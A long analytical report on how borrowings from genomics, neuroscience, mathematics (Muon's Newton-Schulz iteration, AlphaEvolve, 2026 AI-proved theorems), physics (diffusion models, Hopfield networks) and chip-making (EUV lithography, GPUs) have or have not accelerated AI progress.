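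Part of that gap may come from transformers being harder to train on DNA. In *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), transformers with a billion parameters kept failing about 10,000 steps into training until the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, by a factor of ten. Biology was only one reason for the new design. Ku and colleagues also wanted filters that run fast on NVIDIA's chips, and StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a transformer, a speedup that would be useful for any kind of data.

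The clearest example of these ideas returning to language models is Hyena Edge, a model for phones described in Liquid AI's *Convolutional Multi-Hybrids for Edge Devices*. The company designed it with an automated search over 18 kinds of convolution and cited both the original Hyena paper and StripedHyena 2 as inspiration. The final design replaced two thirds of the attention layers. It beat a transformer of the same size on language tests and responded up to 30% faster to long inputs on a Samsung phone. The knowledge probably moved with researchers as much as through papers. NVIDIA's short biography *Michael Poli* credits Poli with work on Hyena, HyenaDNA, Evo and StripedHyena 2, and Poli is also a founding scientist at Liquid AI.

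Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new search for model designs suited to phones. It scored candidates on more than 50 tests and timed them on real devices, because the stand-in measures in the earlier search method had proved unreliable. The search repeatedly selected convolutions only three tokens wide, plus a few attention layers. Adding long convolutions did not improve quality and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. Short filters were already part of Hyena in early 2023, before anyone applied it to DNA. So the design kept a component from the language work and left out the very long filters that genomes require, at least for small models that read up to 32,000 tokens.

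There is no sign that the work on genomics has made frontier models more capable. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that earlier hybrid designs struggled to replace transformers as the standard for language, partly because they saved time only on very long inputs, where their recall of details was also worst. However, frontier laboratories keep their designs secret, and one of the paper's authors is Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, so outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI has made some use of the work.

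Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA, has given AI researchers useful knowledge about how learning works, though so far nobody has used it to build a better model. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and many researchers had assumed that this ability came from special properties of human language. *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, the non-profit laboratory that led the project, reports that Breslow and colleagues found the same ability in the DNA model, which did better than language models of similar size. The result suggests that the ability is a general effect of scale and structured data.

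### What AlphaFold gave back

AlphaFold has had far more success in biology than Evo, but most of its traceable borrowings also came from general AI. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, took attention from language models and a fill-in-the-blank training task from the earlier language model BERT. It also used a method from image recognition to learn from its own confident predictions. DeepMind's researchers added parts designed for molecules. *Triangle updates* help keep the estimated distances among any three building blocks of a protein consistent. *Invariant point attention* gives the same answer whichever way the protein is turned.

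Leading language models with published designs, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's V3, contain neither part. This is unsurprising, because text has no three-dimensional shape. DeepMind itself dropped invariant point attention from AlphaFold 3 in 2024 and replaced it with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. There is no good example of an AlphaFold component being adopted elsewhere in AI, though AlphaFold may have helped the field less directly by attracting money and talented people, some of whom went on to biology companies with roots in AI laboratories.

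### Whether brain science has more to offer

Marblestone believes that AI researchers have concentrated too much on the brain's architecture and how it learns, and too little on the objectives it learns to meet. A language model trains mostly on one simple objective, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specialised objectives into the brain, which switch on at different stages of development so that a child's brain is always working on something worth learning. If he is right, these objectives could help explain why people learn from so much less data than AI systems do.

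The details come from Steven Byrnes, who also made the low estimate of algorithmic progress. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, mainly the cortex, and a *steering subsystem* of older regions with inborn reactions. For example, a small dark thing scuttling towards the body sets off an inborn flinch. Other parts of the brain learn to predict the flinch, and because they draw on everything a person knows, the word "spider" can eventually set off the same reaction. Evolution could therefore attach rewards to abstract ideas that did not exist when the brain evolved. As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of brain cells, mostly from mice, that found many more kinds of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex. We would expect this if evolution had wired many separate reactions there, but the evidence is indirect because nobody yet knows what most of those cells do.

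Patel objected that AI usually came first. After the original idea of the artificial neuron, he said, AI researchers repeatedly found something that worked, and neuroscientists then noticed something similar in the brain. Marblestone largely agreed that the best current theories of brain computation came from AI. The dopamine story fits Patel's pattern well, but convolutional networks do not, because Hubel and Wiesel's recordings preceded them.

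Sutton, whose own method began in animal psychology, made a broader case against borrowing in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that over seventy years, researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and then lost to general methods that used more computation. Language models are the most striking example since. Marblestone admitted being surprised by how well scaling works. But its success does not mean that a better objective would be useless. A method that needed a thousandth of the data would be worth a great deal to a laboratory already spending billions on training.

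Contact between the two fields has narrowed. AI papers cite psychology less than they used to. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 papers in neuroscience journals and found AI terms in 3% of them. The scientists who wrote that 3% had become increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists since 1970. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) reports more optimistically that the fields are still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative disease. But using AI to spot Alzheimer's disease in brain scans is unlikely to lead to a new way for machines to learn.

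Marblestone's remedy is to map brains on a large scale. A *connectome* is a wiring diagram of a nervous system. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 a consortium released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the animal's brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to simulate its brain, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that make it extend its mouthparts to feed.

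A first complete mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars with established methods, according to a Wellcome Trust report that Marblestone cites. E11 Bio, which began under Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, hopes to reduce this to tens of millions. Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, the human steering regions and the brains of several other mammals with different social instincts, which he estimates would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. Technology companies spend far more than that on AI infrastructure, so money is not the main obstacle. Marblestone approached AI laboratories for funding seven or eight years before the interview and found little interest.

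A bigger problem is that the maps may arrive too late. Marblestone thought they could be ready in about ten years with a very large effort, and conceded that they would hardly matter if AI transformed the world within a few years. A map also shows only which cells connect, not how strongly they connect or by what rule the connections change. Patel pointed out that researchers can read every number inside a language model and still cannot explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that a map would at least rule out many theories at once, whereas separate experiments take years to test them one by one.

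Some researchers want to go further and fully simulate a particular brain, which they call *whole brain emulation*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that this work might first lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which combines parts copied from the brain with ordinary engineering. Because an AI developer needs only one or two of the brain's mechanisms, while an emulation has to reproduce everything that matters, the research might reveal enough about how the cortex learns for someone to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone could emulate a person. Bostrom thought this kind of AI could be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. He saw that risk as a reason for caution about promoting emulation research, even if emulations themselves would be fairly safe.

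Marblestone's programme would take this shortcut by design, since it looks for the brain's objectives without trying to emulate a whole person. It also adds a reason for Bostrom's worry. Marblestone describes Byrnes's view that a system probably needs far fewer inborn drives to become highly capable than to acquire anything like human social instincts and ethics. If that is right, brain research could reveal how to make AI more powerful well before it reveals what makes people care about one another.

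## Case histories from mathematics

Mathematics seems like it should reach AI faster than any other science. A programmer can try out a published formula the same afternoon, whereas mapping a mouse brain takes years, and nearly everything a language model does consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The clearest recent example of AI borrowing from mathematics is Muon, a method for training neural networks that relies on a calculation from around 1970 in numerical analysis, the study of how to compute things quickly and accurately enough.

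### An old calculation in a new optimizer

Training programs use backpropagation to find how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and a rule called the *optimizer* then determines how to change each weight. For about a decade, most developers used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the change to each weight separately, based on the size of its recent corrections.

Muon updates a whole table of weights, or matrix, at once. It averages the recent corrections into a matrix M. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its *singular values*. In a typical M a few singular values are large and the rest are tiny, so an ordinary update changes the model mostly along a few directions. Muon keeps the directions but makes the singular values roughly equal to 1, so that the faint directions count about as much as the strong ones. If M =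 UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions, Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ.

The textbook way to find U and V runs slowly on AI chips. When Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, tried it on a small language model, each training step took twice as long. Muon uses the Newton-Schulz iteration instead. The program divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1, and then repeats one calculation several times:

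new X = 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This changes every singular value x in the same way:

new x = 1.5x − 0.5x³

A singular value of 0.5 becomes about 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. A value of exactly 1 stays the same, because 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The program only multiplies and adds matrices, which is what AI chips do best, and it never has to compute the singular values.

The cubic formula increases x slowly when x is very small, because x³ is then negligible and each step only multiplies x by about 1.5. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a different formula, 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, with coefficients found by a trial-and-error computer search.

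| Step | Cubic, from 0.5 | Cubic, from 0.01 | Jordan's formula, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.022 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.034 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.051 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.699 |

Each step of Jordan's formula needs three matrix multiplications, while a cubic step needs two, but even seven cubic steps would raise 0.01 only to 0.17. Jordan's formula never converges to 1, and Amsel and colleagues estimate that its error stays at about 0.3. Numerical analysts often want sixteen correct digits and would normally reject such a method, but it is accurate enough for training a neural network.

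Björck and Bowie published an iteration of this kind in 1971, 53 years before Muon. In the decades between, numerical analysts found methods that need far fewer steps, but most of these involve inverting matrices or other operations that are poorly suited to AI chips. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a recent effort to speed up Muon, adds that numerical analysts had mostly aimed for high accuracy on ordinary processors. So Muon's designers used the older method instead of the later ones. Their choice is good evidence that AI has borrowed from mathematics, but also some evidence that it doesn't depend on the newest mathematics.

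*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) traces the idea of evening out the singular values to Shampoo, an optimizer introduced in 2018 by AI researchers, not numerical analysts. In 2022 another group evened out each correction and then averaged the results. Muon averages the corrections first, which works better. Numerical analysis supplied a way to do the computationally heavy part efficiently, and with low-precision numbers that had caused trouble for Shampoo.

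### How much Muon saves

Jordan and colleagues reported that the Muon optimizer gets over 30% more out of each training example and adds less than 3% to the running time. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then tried it on larger models and found that it doubled compute efficiency, a result that *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites as established. Another paper, *Muon* (2025), found that models trained with Muon needed 48% to 52% of the computation that AdamW required to reach the same error.

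The most careful comparison gives a much smaller figure. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers and tuned each one's settings, because a badly tuned AdamW makes any rival look better than it is. Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, little of the speedup would remain at the size of a frontier model. The 2025 *Muon* paper found the opposite, that Muon's advantage grew slightly as models got larger. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026), Muon did not consistently beat Adam even in controlled tests.

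For the largest models, the best public evidence is which optimizer companies choose when their own money is at stake. Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI adopted Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek chose Muon for most parts of its model because the model learns faster and more stably with it. *On MUON optimization* (2026) finds that Muon and its variants are overrepresented, compared with AdamW, among the most capable models whose developers disclose their optimizer. This finding tells us little about the leading American laboratories, which rarely disclose their optimizers.

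Some of Moonshot's success was luck. *Dion3* (2026) notes that the training software of the time happened to store numbers in a layout that suited Muon, and that newer versions have dropped this layout. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, so the Newton-Schulz steps take little compute. Engineers building a different kind of model might save less, or have to do more work for the same saving.

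If Muon doubles efficiency, it equals about three and a half months of progress at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain per year. If the gain is only 1.1-fold, it equals about two weeks. It is harder to judge how much credit numerical analysis deserves. On a small model, finding the singular values exactly would have cancelled a twofold gain, so the method would have been almost pointless without a shortcut. But Jordan's coefficients came from a computer search, and AI researchers who had never heard of Newton-Schulz might have found a workable formula the same way.

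### What numerical analysts added

Muon's success then drew numerical analysts to the problem. Amsel and colleagues, who work at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, replaced Jordan's single formula with a series of formulas, one for each step. Suppose every singular value lies between 0.001 and 1. Their first formula makes the largest remaining distance from 1 as small as possible across that range. This narrows the range, so a different formula is best for the second step, and so on. They proved that choosing the best formula at each step also gives the best overall result.

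The mathematics is again mostly old. Pafnuty Chebyshev was studying in the 1850s how to approximate functions with the smallest worst-case error, and a 2014 paper by Chen and Chow had already adapted the Newton-Schulz formula from step to step. Polar Express doesn't quite fit the definition of outside science because it aimed to improve AI training, but it drew on expertise from outside AI.

Tests on GPT-2 models compared Polar Express with Jordan's formula by measuring loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After one billion tokens of training, the larger model's loss was 3.398 with Jordan's formula and 3.340 with Polar Express. After ten billion tokens, the losses were 2.921 and 2.913, so the advantage had shrunk to about a seventh of its earlier size. Polar Express still requires no extra computation per step, because the program computes the formulas once in advance.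 Developers of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, have adopted it.

In one ablation, they varied the number of Polar Express steps from 2 to 30 and also tried the exact calculation. Two or three steps gave a worse model than five or six, but neither more steps nor the exact calculation improved it further. A perfect and instantaneous way of computing UVᵀ would therefore have made the model no better, and it would have saved little time because the steps took only a small part of the total time.

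The steps can take more computation on very large models, and researchers continue to trim them. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) starts the iteration from a better point, so it needs one fewer step. DeepSeek instead uses ten steps in two stages, twice the usual number. Theorists are meanwhile trying to explain why Muon works, nearly two years after it was first used in practice. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) examines whether stopping after a few steps might help, whereas earlier analyses treated it purely as a source of error.

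### AlphaEvolve's two discoveries about matrices

Muon used mathematics developed by humans, but with AlphaEvolve, AI began to produce mathematics that looked directly useful for AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. Two of its results concern matrix multiplication and are easy to confuse.

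AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Because a 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices with complex entries that takes 48, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

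Removing one multiplication in 49 reduces the count by 2%. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but that count omits most of what affects performance on a real chip. Such methods replace multiplications with a larger number of additions, while AI chips typically do a multiplication and an addition as one operation. They also move more data and accumulate more rounding error. The need for complex numbers is less of an obstacle now, because a later 48-multiplication method, listed in a University of Lille catalogue, doesn't use them. Google DeepMind presented its method as a mathematical discovery and attributed no savings to it.

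The savings came from a much more mundane discovery, a better rule for dividing matrix multiplications into blocks. Programs have to divide them because a large matrix does not fit into a chip's fastest memory, and badly chosen blocks leave the chip idle until data arrives. The rule AlphaEvolve found made one important piece of code 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

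None of these savings required a new theorem, and they are small by industry standards. If the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grows by 1% in a little over two days. But Google can keep using such a program, and the gains add up. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system now regularly helps design Google's AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

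Mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them and matched it on 36. The same system also advanced AI training in the same year. Neither gain depended on the other, so they had a common cause rather than one spilling over into the other.

### The theorems of 2026

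In the autumn of 2026, AI settled some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and computer science within two months. If new theorems speed up AI, this many major results should eventually have a noticeable effect on its progress.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two variables, so that fixing one fixes the other. Some of these puzzles have a solution that obeys nearly all the rules, while in others no solution obeys more than a few. The proof shows that telling the two kinds apart is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It also follows that a method from the 1990s for dividing a network into two groups, which always achieves at least 87.8% of the greatest possible number of links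 between them, has the best guarantee of any fast method, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function and implies that the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that two organisations behind Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day.

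Later that week OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for *linear programming*. This is the problem of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest set of deliveries, when the cost and all the limits are weighted sums. Earlier algorithms with a guaranteed speed could need more steps if the numbers in the problem had more digits. The number of steps in the new one depends only on the number of variables and limits. Whether such an algorithm existed was still an open question in February, when Natura (2026) proved a related result and showed what further step would settle it.

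No one is yet known to have used any of these three results to train or run an AI model, and it is hard to see how anyone would use the first two. The Unique Games theorem establishes what programmers cannot achieve, so it may save them some wasted effort but doesn't give them a faster program. Mathematicians had already spent more than a century working out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so an engineer who wanted to use one of those consequences could have assumed it and checked whether the program worked.

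A proof sometimes matters more for its methods than for its conclusion, but nobody can yet read this one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. AI systems may be able to extract the useful ideas, and the length would be much less of an obstacle for them than for a person. Until someone does this, we know that the hypothesis is true but not much about why.

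### Worst cases and everyday cases

The linear programming result may change little, although it looks the most practical of the three because airlines, factories and data centres all solve such problems. Most users rely on the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s. Theorists have long known how to construct problems on which common versions of it take an extremely long time, but these problems rarely arise in practice. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

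OpenAI's second result that week, a negative one, supports the same point. The simplex method treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians had hoped a reasonably short path always connects any two corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a solid whose paths were 5% longer than the original conjecture allowed, but that left a weaker version open. OpenAI's model has now disproved the weaker version too. On some solids even the shortest path is extremely long, so no version of the simplex method can be fast from every starting corner, but the disproof did not make the method any slower at practical tasks such as scheduling deliveries.

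A worst-case theorem covers every possible input, including those that never arise in practice. AI researchers have been right to ignore such theorems before. Around 1990, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of just three artificial neurons is NP-hard. Engineers now routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. They find very good weights, though not the best possible ones, because their data and networks are very unlike the hard cases in the proof.

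Nobody trains language models with linear programming, either. The error depends on the weights in a far more complicated way than a weighted sum, and optimizers such as Muon don't try to find the exact best answer. A faster linear programming algorithm could help with secondary tasks, such as deciding which jobs run on which chips. AlphaEvolve's improvement to that kind of scheduling saved 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which suggests that such gains are real but modest.

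### The results most likely to matter

A better test would use results about operations that AI models perform. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists two among the October papers. One multiplies n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows no faster than about n^2.25, compared with n³ for the school method. The other computes exact Fourier transforms in fewer than the usual n log n steps. The Hyena language models use Fourier transforms to handle long texts, so a better method could in principle help them too.

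The first result will be useless for training unless its constant factor, which the exponent leaves out, is much smaller than that of the previous record. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, a thousand times less. The previous record exponent, about 2.37, implies a saving of more than 300-fold on the same matrices, but nobody uses that method because its constant factor is so large that it would be faster only on matrices far larger than any computer could hold. The faster Fourier transform would save less. For an input of a million numbers, log n is about 20, so even removing that factor completely would save at most 20-fold, and the new method may save much less.

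The main limit on this test is how little time has passed. By early December 2026, the October results were two months old, and the other two had been out for about two weeks or less. Training a leading model takes about three months, so even a model whose training began the day the October results were released would not be ready until January. Before that, someone would have to turn the proof into efficient code and try it on small models. Muon went very quickly from a contest for tiny models in 2024 to a trillion-parameter model in 2025, but it started from a formula that fits on one line.

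Frontier laboratories could also be using the results in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the proofs with their own models and staff, so they avoided the usual wait for news from a university, but outsiders might not hear about a useful application for years, if at all.

The discoveries of autumn 2026 all show AI advancing mathematics, but none yet shows that the results help advance AI. AI companies seem to value the work partly as a measure of what their models can do. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a long-standing bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros obey it. Anthropic titled its announcement *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematical problems also serve as training tasks, and forecasters such as Patel treat AI's rapid progress on them as a hint of what to expect in AI research. Neither use depends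 on the theorems having applications.

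## Case histories from physics and chip-making

AI has drawn on physics in two ways. Programmers have adapted equations that physicists wrote for gases and magnets, much as Muon's designers adapted a formula from numerical analysis. Chip manufacturers have used optics and plasma physics to make computing cheaper, which takes far longer than adapting an equation.

### From thermodynamics to image generators

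A program that generates pictures must learn which arrangements of pixels are likely. It can easily give any picture a score, but to turn that score into a probability it must divide by the sum of the scores of all possible pictures. There are far too many to add up. Physicists face the same kind of sum when they calculate how likely each arrangement of atoms is. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski showed how to compare two such sums by gradually changing one physical system into another, even if the system never settles during the change. His result belongs to *non-equilibrium thermodynamics*, the study of heat and energy in systems that are still changing.

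Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, turned gradual change into a way of generating pictures, now known as a *diffusion model*. Their program destroys a training picture little by little, and a neural network learns to repair the damage. At each step, every pixel changes according to

new value = √(1 − β) × old value + √β × random noise

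where β is a small number that sets how much noise to add. After enough steps, usually 1,000 in their image experiments, almost nothing of the picture remains. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

The method works because the steps are small. If a step adds only a little bell-curve noise, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, as mathematicians had known since the 1940s. The network therefore only has to estimate an average and a spread for each step, which avoids computing the impossible sum.

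For five years the method attracted little attention. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, knew of no earlier demonstration that it could produce high-quality pictures, so they provided one. They trained efficiently by jumping straight to any step:

picture after t steps = √a × original + √(1 − a) × random noise

"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" adds noise to a picture in steps and scales the original picture by √a, where a is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far and β is the variance of the noise added at each step. In the paper, √a is about 0.28 after 500 steps and 0.006 after 1,000. The network was trained to predict the noise, without the weights that the theory gave to errors at different steps. On a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the model scored 13.5 with the theoretical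 weights and 3.2 without them, so a large part of the improvement came from departing from the theory. The network combined convolutions with attention, both already standard in AI.

AI researchers might have reached diffusion models without thermodynamics. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, one line of work began with Aapo Hyvärinen's *score matching*, a statistical method that learns how to change a picture to make it more likely, without computing the impossible sum. Ho and colleagues showed that their training method was nearly equivalent to score matching. But the image generators built on score matching also borrowed from physics, since they produced pictures with an equation Paul Langevin published in 1908 for particles jostled by a fluid. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives another derivation, based on smooth flows.

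Random noise is not essential either. In *Cold Diffusion*, Bansal, Borgnia and Chu (2022) replaced it with blurring, masking and even the gradual addition of an animal photograph, and their programs could still generate pictures. They kept Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' plan of destroying a picture gradually and learning to restore it.

Diffusion spread quickly once it worked. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 appeared less than two years after the 2020 paper. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) connects DALL·E 2 to the way ink spreads through water. Developers now also use diffusion for video and sound, and some are trying it on text. *FastDiSS* (2026) aims to match the quality of many-step text generation in only a few steps. But most leading language models still generate one token at a time, so diffusion has probably contributed little to their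 progress.

### An older borrowing from magnets

Physicists had influenced neural networks long before this. A *spin glass* is a metal whose magnetic atoms pull each other in conflicting directions, so it has many arrangements with low energy. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how the physicist John Hopfield used the same mathematics to build a memory in 1982. He set the connections between artificial neurons so that each stored pattern had low energy. Given a damaged pattern, the network changes one neuron at a time, never raising the energy, and usually recovers the original. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues added random changes to make the *Boltzmann machine*, in which a state becomes exponentially less likely as its energy rises, as in Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases.

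John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but today's language models hardly use Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines, the designs they are known for. In 2006 Hinton's group used simplified Boltzmann machines to prepare deep networks for training, but within about six years better methods and more data had made this unnecessary. Language models still use Boltzmann's formula to turn scores into probabilities for the next token, and developers call the setting that controls randomness the "temperature". In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a modern version of Hopfield's network performs the same calculation as attention. The transformer had been introduced three years earlier, so the connection helps to explain attention but did not lead to it.

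### From X-ray telescopes to AI chips

Chip factories print circuits with light, a process called *lithography*. A machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and the factory repeats this dozens of times to build up the circuit. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. When the Dutch company ASML began making these machines in 1984, chipmakers used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, according to the company's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). They later moved to deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, at 13.5 nanometres.

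EUV required physics that chipmakers had never needed. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and has mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors hardly reflect it, so these have dozens of thin layers, spaced to make the faint reflections from each layer add up. Russian researchers had studied such mirrors in the 1970s, and Americans tested similar optics for X-ray microscopes and telescopes. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections, so the source must be extremely bright. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun.

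VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, follows the research from 1981. Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images in 1986 to an audience that seemed not to believe him. Bell Laboratories made a similar proposal to the American government that year, and reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as a tenth of a micrometre. By 1988 scientists from a laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had taken up the idea. The largest sums came later, mostly from chip companies:

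| Years | Who paid | What they funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | DARPA, the US military research agency | Advanced lithography, about $1 billion |
| 1992 | Intel | Its own EUV research, $200 million |
| 1994 to about 1997 | US Department of Energy | A national EUV programme |
| From 1997 | Intel and partners | EUV work at government laboratories, $250 million |
| 2012 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC | ASML's EUV programme, $6 billion in return for shares |

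The EUV effort nearly ended when the Department of Energy stopped funding it. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* recounts that Andy Grove, the head of Intel, pounded the table in anger at the proposal to fund EUV, but gave in because his colleague Gordon Moore saw no alternative. *EUV LLC*, a history of the resulting consortium, concludes that American research would have stopped around 1997 without the consortium. Japanese and European groups might have continued, though probably more slowly.

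Nobody could tell in advance which branch of physics would be useful. In 1997 an industry task force ranked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography fourth among the candidates, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM, NTT and Canon eventually gave up on X-rays, and Nikon gave up on electrons.

The first products containing EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, 38 years after the research began. ASML estimates that a factory needs nine EUV steps to make a "7-nanometre" chip that would take 34 steps with deep ultraviolet light. EUV saves many steps, but chipmakers could make such chips without it. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, came from a TSMC process that used no EUV.

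NVIDIA's H100 chip was made using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, unlike its predecessor, the A100. In early 2023, the H100 offered about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, according to figures from Epoch AI. This difference does not measure the value of EUV, because the H100 also had a better design and NVIDIA may have kept much of the saving as profit. EUV probably matters more for newer chips, whose finer details would take even more steps to print with the older light.

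None of this research was meant to help AI, and for AI developers nearly all of it was a spillover. The first scientists wanted better telescopes and microscopes, Intel made its money mainly from personal computers, and the first products with chips made using EUV were phones.

### Graphics processors

AI developers also benefited from video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer repeats similar calculations for millions of pixels, so companies such as NVIDIA built graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. Neural networks also need many similar calculations. In 2007 NVIDIA released software that made its GPUs much easier to use for other work, and in 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained networks built from Boltzmann machines up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Three years later, AlexNet learned to recognise images using two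 graphics cards made for gamers.

GPUs are now the main hardware for training AI, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). This spillover came from the games industry rather than a science, and gamers paid for most of it. NVIDIA began adding circuits specifically for neural networks in 2017, and by 2023 it earned more from data centres than from games. AI companies now pay for most of the improvements themselves, so even a boom in gaming would do little for AI.

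### Better chips and more spending

In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from $3.8 billion to about $60 billion in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose 40-fold. If chips had not improved, the same spending would still have bought 16 times as much computing power as at the start.

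Chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Physics accounts for only part of this gain, because price-performance also depends on how engineers design the chips and how much sellers charge. In late 2025, each dollar Google spent on its own TPU v6e chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. That gap is as large as the whole improvement since early 2023, and much of it reflects NVIDIA's profit margin. A price war among chipmakers could therefore give AI companies as much extra computing power as several years of research.

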